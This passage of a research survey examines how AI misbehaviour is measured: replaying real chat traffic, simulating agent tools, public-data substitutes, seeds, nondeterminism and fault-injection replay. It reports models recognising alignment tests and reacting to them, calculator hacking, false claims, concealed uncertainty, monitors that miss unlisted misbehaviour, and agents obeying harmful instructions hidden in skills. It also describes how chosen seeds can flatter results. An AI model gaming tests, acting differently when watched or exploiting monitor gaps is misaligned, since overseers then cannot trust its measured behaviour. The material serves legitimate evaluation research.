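This is strong evidence that simulated conversations resemble real ones, which is expected because they are real conversations with a new last reply. It is weaker evidence about behaviour, because a model may recognise a transcript as a test when asked to classify it without having been suspicious while it was working. In each of the 15 sets of scheming tests that Williams and colleagues report, the classifier identified at least 99.6% of the transcripts as tests. Yet in eight of those sets, the model's reasoning never mentioned being in an alignment test. The pooled figure of 26.8% comes mainly from one large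 set, on sabotaging safety tests, where the share was 43.7%.

A model could also react to signs of a test without writing anything about them. To measure the effect on behaviour, a tester would have to give the model the same request with and without those signs and compare what it does. Williams and colleagues had monitors rate, from 0 to 100, how far metagaming influenced the model's decisions. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests and 0.08 in real conversations. But these ratings are the monitors' interpretations of the model's reasoning, and the tests differ from the real conversations in many other ways.

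Because most ChatGPT traffic is harmless, the averages could also hide high awareness in the few conversations where serious misbehaviour is possible. A reader of the forum post asked about this possibility. A reply said that a tool error or an unexpected file change can prompt the model to mention a test. Its writer thinks this explains why awareness was slightly lower in simulation, where fewer such surprises occur. If so, the small gap between the first two rows of the table is another sign of environment error.

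### Simulated tools for agents

An agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot because its next step depends on what its tools return. In the airline example, the new agent might look up a flight that the old one never checked. Connecting it to the live booking system would answer the query, but the agent could then change real bookings, the kind of harm the test is meant to forecast.

Williams and colleagues had a language model write the tool's responses instead. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had used its coding agent. The simulator could draw on four sources of information:

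- the original session, so that a repeated command could get the original result, including any failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed a discriminator based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

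The result shows that this discriminator couldn't tell the endings apart. GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, so it may have missed flaws in responses that it would have written itself. In a second, more direct check of the rates, GPT-5.4 continued its own past sessions with simulated tools. Its misalignment rates were similar to those in real use ("just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI). The researchers also used the method to forecast GPT-5.5's behaviour, but the paper gives no later rates to compare with that forecast.

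The original session is least useful when the new agent takes a different path, because the simulator has to generate more of the responses itself. A new kind of misbehaviour is likely to involve such a path, so the simulation may be least reliable in the cases a developer most needs to test.

### A public substitute for private traffic

Only OpenAI has access to its traffic, so outsiders can't repeat these tests on the same conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to let their conversations be published.

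GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 wrote new final replies to 100,000 of these WildChat conversations. The average error against real rates was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× when the prefixes came from recent ChatGPT traffic. In 63.9% of comparisons, replaying WildChat conversations correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less. This is better than chance, but would be a poor basis for choosing between two similar models.

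In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the analysis to five models. 95% of the forecasts were off by less than a factor of about 11. WildChat prompts also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, even though people had written them long before the behaviour first appeared. Old conversations can therefore expose a new fault if it doesn't depend on new kinds of request.

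About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two messages from the user. Forecasts were much worse for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors at about 37 times those for the other kinds, but they also report an average error of only 3.6× across all misalignment categories. An error can't be smaller than 1×, so the two figures must have been averaged differently, which leaves the size of the difference less clear than its direction.

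Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6× to 4.0×. The error grew most for replies that conceal uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, presumably because the doubt often appears only in the reasoning.

They then used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. They acknowledge that an OpenAI model may favour other OpenAI models. Repeating the comparison with o3 as the judge gave almost the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out such a bias. A ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking misbehaviour in synthetic conversations, also agreed closely on the 11 models the two had in common, which is better evidence because the conversations were different. Sheahan and Carroll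 caution that both methods may mainly measure general quality.

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of deployment simulation, or a report of another AI company using it. Ivanov, an outside researcher, says he has built tests for scheming that models can't distinguish from real use, but he uses a different method. There has also been little criticism. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, describes the deceptive behaviours that OpenAI measured on ordinary prompts as "fully mundane alignment concerns". That is fair for most of those behaviours, and accuracy on common faults doesn't establish accuracy on rare and dangerous ones.

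### Shared grader errors and rare faults

Comparing the forecast with the outcome tests the simulation but not the graders. Suppose the airline's new agent makes 40 false claims per 100,000 replies, both in simulation and in real use, and the grader misses half of them. The forecast and the measured outcome are both 20, so the error is a perfect 1×. If the grader missed every false claim, both would be zero and would still agree. Only human labels on a random sample of replies would reveal the missed claims.

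Grader errors can also differ between the two models being compared. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations led the grader to flag invented facts where there were none, and that this may have affected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently. An apparent rise in misbehaviour could then come from removing those details.

The card does report a test of one diagnostic, the monitor that reads coding sessions, against human labels. The monitor caught 100% and 99.1% of the cases in two datasets of planted sabotage. On 21 real sessions that people had labelled as serious, it gave the correct severity or higher 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline sessions, the figure was 69%. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each session, but the 97.6% still comes from only 21 incidents. If earlier monitoring had found those incidents, verification bias would make the 97.6%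 too high.

OpenAI then removed each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, one at a time, to imitate a kind nobody had listed. The monitor still gave 95% of the serious cases at least the second-highest severity level it had used in practice, but it rated fewer than half of them serious. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read sessions rated serious or worse, so people might never see most cases of a new kind.

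The evidence for the audit for new misbehaviour in ChatGPT is weaker. The audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that is one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new, and Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. This conclusion assumes that the audit never misses a kind that appears at least 10 times in the sample of 700,000. They state this assumption, but one retrospective success is not enough to establish it.

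Even a perfect audit can't find a fault that doesn't occur in the sample. If a fault occurs once in ten million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a million is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 9.5%

Testers would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a failure this rare once, and about 157 million for the same chance of seeing it the 10 times that the audit assumes. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at one in 200,000 messages. For anything rarer, it still uses adversarial tests and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Testers could also oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong and correct the rates afterwards, but they would need to know in advance which conversations those are.

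## What does fixing the random seed establish?

A test that replays the same conversations can still give different results, because the programs that run it also make random choices. They may pick which conversations to include, where to plant a fault, and which word the model writes next. Testers often fix these choices with a seed and publish the seed with the score.

### What a seed can fix

A pseudo-random generator is a formula that turns each number into the next in a way that looks random. A toy version multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16. With a starting number, or seed, of 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10. With a seed of 2, it gives 13, 4, 7, 6, 1. Real generators use more elaborate formulas and much larger numbers.

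In the airline test, seeds can fix four things:

- *Case generation*: which passengers, flights and requests appear in the test.
- *Fault placement*: which runs get a planted fault, and at which tool call.
- *Sampling of model outputs*: the random numbers that the software uses to choose each *token*, a word or part of a word.
- *Bootstrap intervals*: the random samples behind an estimate of uncertainty. A bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the test's own results, with replacement, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of their rates.

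Giving each part its own seed is safer. If all four share one generator, adding a single passenger shifts every later random number and moves the planted faults to other runs.

A seed has the least control over the model's outputs, because it fixes the random numbers used to choose tokens but not the tokens' probabilities. Suppose the model gives the token "confirmed" a probability of 60.01%, so the software chooses it whenever the random number is below 0.6001. A random number of 0.6000 selects "confirmed". If the probability comes out as 59.99% on the next run, the same random number selects a different token.

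Much else can change between two runs with the same seed:

| Source of variation | Example in the airline test |
|---|---|
| Order of arithmetic | Rounding errors slightly shift the model's probabilities |
| Batch size | The server handles the agent's request with three others at night and 40 at noon |
| Hardware and software | The provider moves the model to a different type of chip |
| Model version | The provider updates the model but keeps its name |
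| Tools | The booking tool returns today's free seats, not last week's |
| Clocks | The passenger asks for a flight "tomorrow" |
| Concurrency | Two look-ups start together and finish in either order |

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Many testers try to remove the randomness in a model's outputs by setting its *temperature* to zero. The model gives each possible next token *i* a raw score *y*<sub>i</sub>, called a *logit*. The software converts the logits into probabilities using the temperature *T*:

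*p*<sub>i</sub> = exp(*y*<sub>i</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*y*<sub>j</sub>/*T*)

If two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 99.995% at 0.1. At a temperature of zero, the software picks the token with the highest logit without using a random number, so the seed has no effect and the output should be the same every time.

It often isn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation through these steps:

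1. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition matters. Adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding. Subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.
2. Computing a logit involves many long sums. The programs that do this on a graphics processor (GPU), called *kernels*, split the sums into pieces to keep the whole chip busy. How they split them can depend on how many requests they are handling at once.
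3. A shared server groups requests into batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the server.
4. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits at different times. If two tokens are nearly tied, the highest logit may change.
5. The model continues from whichever token the software chose, so everything after that point can differ.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that generating text rarely needs an operation whose result depends on which GPU core finishes first. The cores' unpredictable finishing order is therefore not why the same prompt gets different answers, according to the lab, although it is a more common explanation. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would also return the same answers, but a user can't control what other users send.

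The lab then asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab used kernels that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

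The differences can affect scores as well as wording. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. Accuracy on the same questions differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs. On 100 college mathematics questions with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o never produced the same text in all ten runs, and it chose the same answer every time for only half of the questions. When Atil and colleagues ran one of the smaller models on their own GPUs, without the usual optimisations for speed, its output was the same every time. That fits the batching explanation, although they couldn't inspect the commercial servers.

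Newer models' outputs also vary. *The Great Pretender* (2026) sent prompts ten times each at temperature zero and found exact-match rates of 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some models don't let users set the temperature, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes of GPT-5.

### Deterministic inference and its cost

*Batch-invariant inference* removes the dependence on other users' requests by making the kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In a typical language model, this requires changes to normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. The usual method for attention divides the stored text into a number of pieces that varies with the load. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of each piece, so the boundaries stay in the same places.

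Making output deterministic slows generation. In Thinking Machines Lab's test of 1,000 requests to a small model, the time rose from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 with an improved attention kernel. It can also slow other users' requests. Gond, Kamath and colleagues, in *LLM-42* (2026), added an eleventh request to a batch of ten. When only that request needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and throughput fell by 56%.

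More recent designs reduce the slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) keeps ordinary fast kernels but controls the shape of the batches they receive, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% extra delay, although this figure comes from the system's own developers.

The open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang both offer deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's mode as building on Thinking Machines Lab's work. An airline can turn on such a mode if it runs an open-weight model on its own servers, but with a hosted model it depends on the provider to do so. *LLM-42* describes deterministic inference as largely confined to debugging and verification.

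Even these modes don't always keep logits identical. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) checked whether logits changed when the server changed the batch, split a prompt differently, or reused stored work from an earlier request. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed all 784 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, with the same attention kernel, it matched in 193 of 296 comparisons between batches and in none of the 90 between different ways of splitting the prompt. SGLang's deterministic mode also had mismatches on Gemma. These results show that an operator needs to test determinism on its own model. They don't show how often the text would differ, because a tiny difference between logits often leaves the chosen token unchanged.

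Qin and colleagues built a system called Vosti, which passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also have a formal proof that it is deterministic under stated assumptions, for a fixed model and deployment configuration. Vosti generates text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than either program's default mode. Qin and colleagues point out that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still produce the wrong output every time.

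### A repeatable wrong answer

Suppose the airline's agent makes a false claim in 2% of conversations, and a tester uses a seed to generate 50 of them. The chance that none contains a false claim is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or 36%. Different seeds would give these results:

| False claims in 50 conversations | Reported rate | Share of seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 36% |
| 1 | 2% | 37% |
| 2 | 4% | 19% |
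| 3 | 6% | 6% |
| 4 or more | 8% or more | 2% |

If the tester uses a seed from the first row and everything else is deterministic, every rerun reports a rate of zero, including a colleague's rerun with the same code and seed. A bootstrap interval doesn't help, because every sample drawn from the 50 sound conversations also contains no false claims. The interval runs from 0% to 0%, and rerunning with the same seed reproduces it.

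By the 3/*n* rule, zero false claims in 50 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Running the same 50 conversations 100 times does not lower that limit. Using 20 seeds to generate 50 new conversations each would give 1,000 conversations. If the true rate were 2%, these would contain about 20 false claims, enough to show that the rate is not zero.

A diagnostic can be repeatable and still miss everything it is meant to detect. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a program that turns successful simulated attacks into detection rules for security-monitoring software. The same attack record always yields the same rule, byte for byte apart from the date. The first version of the rules for attacks on language models detected none of 50 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a public collection. A revised version, generated just as deterministically,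 detected 30 in a simplified test and 15 in real monitoring software.

Repeatability can also follow entirely from the design. In *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support*, Gárate, Chausa and colleagues (2026) specify a system that follows fixed rules to either recommend a class of antibiotic or abstain. The test compares the system's decisions with expected answers on a fixed set of synthetic patients. They describe identical outputs across runs as "expected by design" and report no test results. They used no real patient data, make no claim about clinical effectiveness, and call this kind of check necessary but not sufficient for clinical use.

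### What the spread between runs measures

Running a test with several seeds shows how much the result depends on the choices those seeds control. If each seed generates new conversations, the spread in results reflects differences between conversations as well as randomness in the agent's replies. If the seeds change only the replies, the spread doesn't show how the agent would do on other conversations.

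Suppose a test has *K* conversations, the agent fails in conversation *i* with probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, and failures are independent. The variance of the measured failure rate is:

- rerunning the same conversations: Σ *p*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>) / *K*²
- drawing new conversations from the same population each time: *p̄*(1 − *p̄*) / *K*, where *p̄* is the average failure probability

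Suppose an agent fails whenever a passenger has two bookings under one name, and never otherwise. If one of the 50 conversations has such a passenger, every rerun gives exactly one failure, so the spread is zero. If such passengers make up 2% of the population, the number of failures in new sets of 50 would have a standard deviation of about one. A tester who saw only the reruns might wrongly conclude that the measured 2% failure rate was precise.

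Maiorano reran two fixed sets of attacks five times each. The 23 attacks on a deliberately vulnerable web shop got past its defences eight times in every run. The 17 attacks on a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 8, 8, 8, 10 and 8 times. The runs were simply made one after another, with the chatbot's temperature at about 0.7, although the paper calls them "seeds". The identical web shop results show that it responds consistently to those 23 attacks, but not that its defences would stop the same share of new ones. A single run against the chatbot could have given a success rate of 47% or 59%.

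Totals can also look steadier than the results behind them. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSafetyBench*, test whether agents follow harmful instructions hidden in *skills*, reusable packages of guidance and files. They ran OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 three times on the same 60 cases, ten from each of six kinds of risk. These were also repeated runs rather than different seeds. The attack succeeded in the following numbers of cases:

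| Kind of risk | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced trust in context | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Exceeding authority | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromised execution | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupted or leaked outputs | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Persistent unsafe state | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Poisoned knowledge or dependencies | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | 25 | 25 | 29 |

The first two runs have the same total, but attacks that corrupted or leaked outputs succeeded three times as often in the second. Someone who reran the benchmark and compared only the totals would think they had reproduced the result exactly.

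Across three runs, the mean success rate was 43.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. Jin and colleagues conclude that the overall result is reasonably stable, which seems fair for the total. But three runs are too few to measure the spread precisely. If the rates follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 2 to 24 points. Jin and colleagues also report that 27 of 30 finer categories varied by at most one case, but this is weak evidence of stability because each category has only two cases.

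Knowing the spread helps in judging a change to the system. Jin and colleagues added safety instructions to Codex, and successful attacks fell from 25 to 18. The drop of seven is larger than the difference of four between the undefended runs, so the instructions probably helped, though the defended figure comes from one run. In another test, on Claude Code with the model GLM-5.1, the count went from 19 to 20 with risky tool calls blocked, which could easily be chance.

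### What seeds are good for

Seeds are most useful for debugging. If the test harness crashes on conversation 412, an engineer can generate the same conversation again and watch what happens. If the crash depends on the model's exact reply, the engineer should also save the reply, because the seed may not reproduce it. A saved snapshot of the whole run also preserves what the tools returned.

A regression test checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. The airline can run the old and new versions of its auditor on the same seeded conversations and look at each verdict that changed. With a fully deterministic system such as the antibiotic rules, any change in output must come from the rules, the cases or the test procedure. An LLM auditor's verdicts can change without any update, so the airline first has to run the old version twice to find out how many do.

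Using the same cases also makes a comparison between two auditors more precise, because neither can benefit from an easier set. Suppose auditor A catches 80 of 100 planted false claims and auditor B catches 85. If each had its own 100 cases, the standard error of the difference would be 5.4 percentage points. If both had the same 100, and B caught six that A missed while A caught one that B missed, the standard error would be 2.6 points. Even then, seven disagreements are too few to settle which auditor is better.

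The pairing works less well for the agents themselves. Two agents can start with the same passenger and seed, but once one makes an extra tool call, they use the remaining random numbers for different decisions.

A published seed lets outsiders detect some altered results. If the airline also publishes its code and data, an outsider can regenerate the test and check the reported figures. Maiorano also publishes a *hash* of each set of attacks, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as a different software version. Even when everything matches, the outsider has confirmed only that the published inputs produce the published result, and still can't tell how many other seeds the airline tried.

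### Choosing a favourable seed

Trying more seeds makes a flattering result very likely. In the example with a true rate of 2%, each seed has a 36% chance of showing no false claims. The chance that at least one of *k* seeds does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.36)<sup>*k*</sup>

The chance that at least one run scores zero is about 90% with five seeds and about 99% with ten. A vendor could run ten, publish the best one with all its code, and invite anyone to reproduce the zero. Every published figure would be genuine. A developer can make the same selection unintentionally by rerunning a test after a disappointing score and stopping after a good one.

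The remedy is to fix the list of seeds before the first run and report the result for each. Some runs fail for technical reasons, so the tester also needs a rule for discarding them that doesn't depend on the score. Maiorano's first attempt used up the chatbot's daily token allowance after the second run, which made the later counts misleading. The study's rule is to discard a run if more than half of its attacks end in a server error or time out.

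Publishing the seed in advance is risky if the developer of the system under test can use it to generate the test cases and tune the system to them. A tester may therefore need to keep the seeds of a held-out test secret until the system is frozen.

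## What does comparison with a fault-free run establish?

A tester who can repeat a case can run it once unchanged and once with a planted fault. If the airline's agent moves the booking correctly in the first run but makes a false claim in the second, the tester can conclude that the fault caused the false claim only if nothing else relevant changed between the runs.

### Golden runs and error propagation

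The method comes from *software fault injection*, in which engineers insert errors into a working program to see how well it copes. Winter, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Error Propagation Analysis for Multithreaded Programs*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Run the program without a fault and record a detailed trace, the golden run.
2. Run it again on the same inputs with one fault, such as a corrupted memory address.
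3. Compare the two traces and treat every difference as an effect of the fault.

Engineers call this *error-propagation analysis*. A difference can be a *data violation*, where the same instruction handles a different value, or a *control-flow violation*, where the program runs instructions in a different order. The comparison can show a fault spreading through the program's internal state even if the program doesn't crash. With the airline's agent, the traces might match until the booking tool returns a wrong date, then differ in the agent's next message and later in the refund it issues.

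The third step assumes that two fault-free runs on the same inputs would leave identical traces. Where they don't, the comparison reports errors that the fault did not cause.

### When two sound runs differ

Leeke and Jhumka studied control software whose main loop runs at irregular intervals. If a controller reads a temperature sensor after 9 milliseconds in one run and after 11 in the next, the readings may differ slightly, and so may every value calculated from them. They proposed replacing the golden run with a *reference model*, a statistical description of the expected outputs. Winter and colleagues object that building one takes a lot of manual work and detailed knowledge of the system, and that some outputs don't follow any well-known distribution.

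Programs that do several things at once have a similar problem. In an example from Winter and colleagues, four threads add the work items 0, 1, 2 and 3 to a shared queue. The queue may hold 0, 1, 2, 3 in one run and 3, 2, 1, 0 in the next, depending on the order in which the threads reach it. The program works equally well either way, but a comparison with the golden run reports the difference as an error. Recording which thread carried out each step doesn't help, because the contents of the shared memory still differ.

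One fix, by Lemos and colleagues, compares traces with methods that biologists use to align DNA sequences. It matches the stable parts of two traces and leaves out the parts that vary even without a fault. This avoids false alarms but misses faults in the omitted parts, which make up most of the trace in multithreaded programs.

*IPA* (Chan, Winter and colleagues) instead compares the faulted run with a set of rules. Its tool runs the program several times without a fault and collects *likely invariants*, statements that held every time. For the queue, one rule is that after a thread adds item 0, the queue contains 0, regardless of its other items or their order. For a program that prices stock options, one rule was that a certain function leaves its input unchanged. When the researchers introduced a bug that altered the input, every faulted run broke this rule but still satisfied another,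 that the function never returns its own input.

The rules need *stability*, meaning that they keep holding in further fault-free runs, and high *coverage*, which is the probability that a fault that takes effect will break a rule. These properties correspond to a low false-positive rate and high sensitivity. Chan and colleagues found stable rules for all six programs they tested, but coverage ranged from 10% to 97%, depending on the program and the type of fault. A comparison that tolerates normal variation can therefore miss most faults, and the tester has to plant faults to measure how many it detects.

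More detailed rules aren't necessarily better. When Winter and colleagues looked for rules about small blocks of code rather than whole functions, the set of rules was still changing after 20 runs.

### Holding the tool responses constant

The assumption of identical traces can fail in more ways for agents than for multithreaded programs. The model may produce different words or call a different tool, and the tools may return new data. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) controls the variation in tool data with a program that sits between an agent and its tools and records each response, along with the tool's name, the arguments and the position of the call.

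The tester then reruns the task. AgentCheck returns the stored response whenever a call matches a recorded one, except at one point, where it substitutes a faulty response. The tester can add a third run with the same fault and a proposed fix. In one scenario, the user asks for India's current population, and AgentCheck replaces the tool's up-to-date figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Three of five agents presented the old figure as current, even though the substituted response included the year.

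A call that isn't in the recording goes to the live tool. This is hard to avoid, because the recording only has responses to calls the agent made. From that point on, the runs may differ because the data has changed since the recording. A model can also leave the recorded path by rewording a search, even when the fault didn't cause the rewording.

Mazumder and Lia tested repeatability by rerunning 36 of their 120 scenarios with the same stored responses. No pass/fail outcome changed. They conclude that a difference between two runs is due to the fault, not to noise. That conclusion is too strong, because even if the 36 scenarios are a random sample, finding no changes is compatible with up to 8% of scenarios changing on a rerun.

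Their own results also contain such changes. They ran the agent built on Llama 3.3 through the suite of faults twice at temperature zero without any fix, once to compare it with other agents and once as a baseline for testing fixes. It passed five of the ten permission-error scenarios the first time and three the second. When tools returned answers to the wrong question, it passed one scenario the first time and three the second.

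A shift of two scenarios in ten can occur when nobody has changed the fault or added a fix. The largest reported improvement is well beyond that. A wrapper that repeats failed tool calls raised the number of timeout scenarios the agent passed from three to ten, because the second call returned the real answer. With the same wrapper, the score on outdated data fell from four to three, which is probably noise.

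AgentCheck labels a fix as confirmed if every check that failed in the faulted run passes in the run with the fix. Mazumder and Lia warn that the label applies to one fault in one scenario and doesn't certify that the agent is safe in general. Even for that one fault, a single pass can mislead. If the agent fails 60% of the time with the fault present, a fix that does nothing will appear to work 40% of the time.

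### Replaying the steps before the fault

Other researchers use the comparison to produce labelled failures for testing diagnostics. *AEGIS* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with tasks that a team of agents solves correctly. Another language model then alters one agent's instructions or replaces its output with an error. If the team now fails, Kong and colleagues keep the run and label it with the agent and the kind of error they planted. This gave them 9,533 labelled runs.

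They set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed, which they say ensures that any later failure results directly from their intervention. But the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a commercially hosted model, and these settings don't guarantee that such a model will give the same output for the same input. If the model makes an unplanned mistake before or after the planted one, the run may fail because of the unplanned mistake but still be labeled with the planted one.

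*Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by replaying the recorded steps of a successful run exactly, inserting an error, and letting the agents continue from there. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026), *Who&When Pro* criticises methods like Aegis because the part of the run before the fault can drift when the agents generate it again. It reports no rate for this drift, so the size of the problem is unknown.

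Replaying the earlier steps exactly rules out drift before the fault, but the agents can still make unrelated mistakes afterwards. Like Aegis, Who&When Pro keeps only the runs that fail. *ReCast* (2026), which uses 6,257 text runs from Who&When Pro, describes the labels as causally grounded because each intervention changed the outcome from success to failure. But each comparison uses only one run with the fault and one without it, so the change could have happened by chance.

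Even when a faulty run closely matches the fault-free run, the fault can leave a marker that shows where it was planted. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined the Who&When Pro runs from ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, and found that they contain no agent reasoning after the planted error. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning therefore finds the error 99.7% of the time. The paper suggests scoring a diagnostic separately on the runs that such a rule gets wrong, but for ALFAgent that leaves only about three runs in 1,000.

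### Five copies that agreed with each other

A tester can also save the state of a run partway through and restore it as often as needed. The clean and faulted runs then have the same history up to that point, if the restored copy matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured whether restored copies match.

The researchers used AgentCE-Bench, a test environment for agents, and wrote their own software to save and restore its state. To check a snapshot, they restored it five times and compared hashes of the restored data. In each of 45 trials, they edited a single field, and the hash comparison detected every edit. When all tools worked reliably, the five copies matched for each of 108 distinct states.

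Pakhomov and Nijkamp then made tool calls fail at random, at a rate of 5% or 20%, and took snapshots of 24 states, either one-third or two-thirds of the way through a task. A fixed script completed the task from each snapshot, so no language model was involved. Before each restored copy continued, its random generator started from the same seed the live run had used.

The five copies agreed with each other in all 24 states at both failure rates. They differed from the live run in nine states at the 5% rate and in 20 at the 20% rate. Some of the other comparisons with the live run show why:

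| Compared with the live run | States that differed, 5% failure rate | States that differed, 20% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh run from the start, same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by replaying the earlier steps | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored snapshot, generator restarted from the seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored snapshot, generator's position restored too | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

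The snapshots did not record the live run's position in its sequence of random numbers. The toy generator from the discussion of seeds gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 when it starts from 7. Suppose a tool call fails whenever the next number is below 3, and the live run makes two calls before the snapshot. It then continues with 8, 11 and 10, so its next three calls succeed. Each restored copy starts again with 6, 1 and 8, so its second call fails. Five copies will all show this failure, even though the live run had no failure after the snapshot.

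The restored copies matched the live run little better than unrelated runs would have. Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated that two independent sequences of tool failures would differ in about 45% of states at the lower failure rate and 84% at the higher one. The copies differed from the live run in 38% and 83% of states. The hashes couldn't reveal the problem because they covered only what the snapshot contained. All the differences disappeared when the generator's position was saved with each snapshot and restored before the copy continued.

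A tester who compared only the final scores would have concluded that the copies were perfect. The scores were identical in every state and condition because the script repeated a failed call until it worked, up to ten times. At a failure rate of 20%, the chance of ten failures in a row is about one in ten million.

The experiment shows that a plausible check can approve a faulty copy. It doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere, since the 24 states are not a random sample and the omission was in the researchers' own software. It also doesn't show whether the fault would change the behavior of an agent run by a language model. A model might respond to an extra tool failure by retrying, like the script, or by giving up and inventing an answer.

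Restoring the generator's position doesn't prove that a snapshot is complete either. In a second environment, AppWorld, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied the database files back, but the program kept using a version it held in memory and gave no error message. They caught this by checking the restored data.

### The same run or the same odds

*Exact replay* means that a restored copy takes the same steps as the original when both receive the same random numbers. *Distributional equality* means only that each outcome has the same probability in both. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a study should state which of the two its conclusion needs and publish the corresponding measurement, which they call a *replay certificate*. For exact replay, this is the share of states in which a restored run agrees with an independently executed reference run. For distributional equality, it is evidence from repeated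 runs that the restored copy and the original differ by less than a margin fixed in advance. None of the methods they reviewed, including Who&When Pro, comes with a replay certificate.

To find out whether a wrong date at step 4 caused the false claim at step 9 of a particular conversation, the airline needs exact replay, since any other difference between the runs could be the cause. Distributional equality is enough to find out whether wrong dates make false claims more common in general.

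Answering the second question also requires the runs to use independent random numbers. The five copies in the snapshot experiment shared a seed, so they count as one observation.

Exact replay may be impossible with a hosted model. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated some requests to one, using the same seed and a temperature of 1, none of the four responses they could compare matched the original. All 34 matched on a server they controlled. Four responses are very few, but the result fits what other researchers have found about commercial models.

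*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) takes the distributional approach. It keeps the recorded actions before a chosen step, has the agent redo that step and continue to the end, and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. A large shift suggests that the step mattered. Shah validated the method on synthetic examples with known causes, so its accuracy on real agents remains to be shown.

### How many runs a comparison needs

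Suppose the airline's agent fails a certain task 30% of the time, and the planted fault has no effect at all. One clean run and one faulted run can then turn out in four ways:

| Clean run | Faulted run | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 49% |
| Succeeds | Fails | 21% |
| Fails | Succeeds | 21% |
| Fails | Fails | 9% |

In the second row, the fault appears to have caused the failure. Testers usually make mistakenly blaming the fault more likely by choosing tasks on which the clean run succeeded. Among those tasks, a harmless fault will appear to cause a failure 30% of the time.

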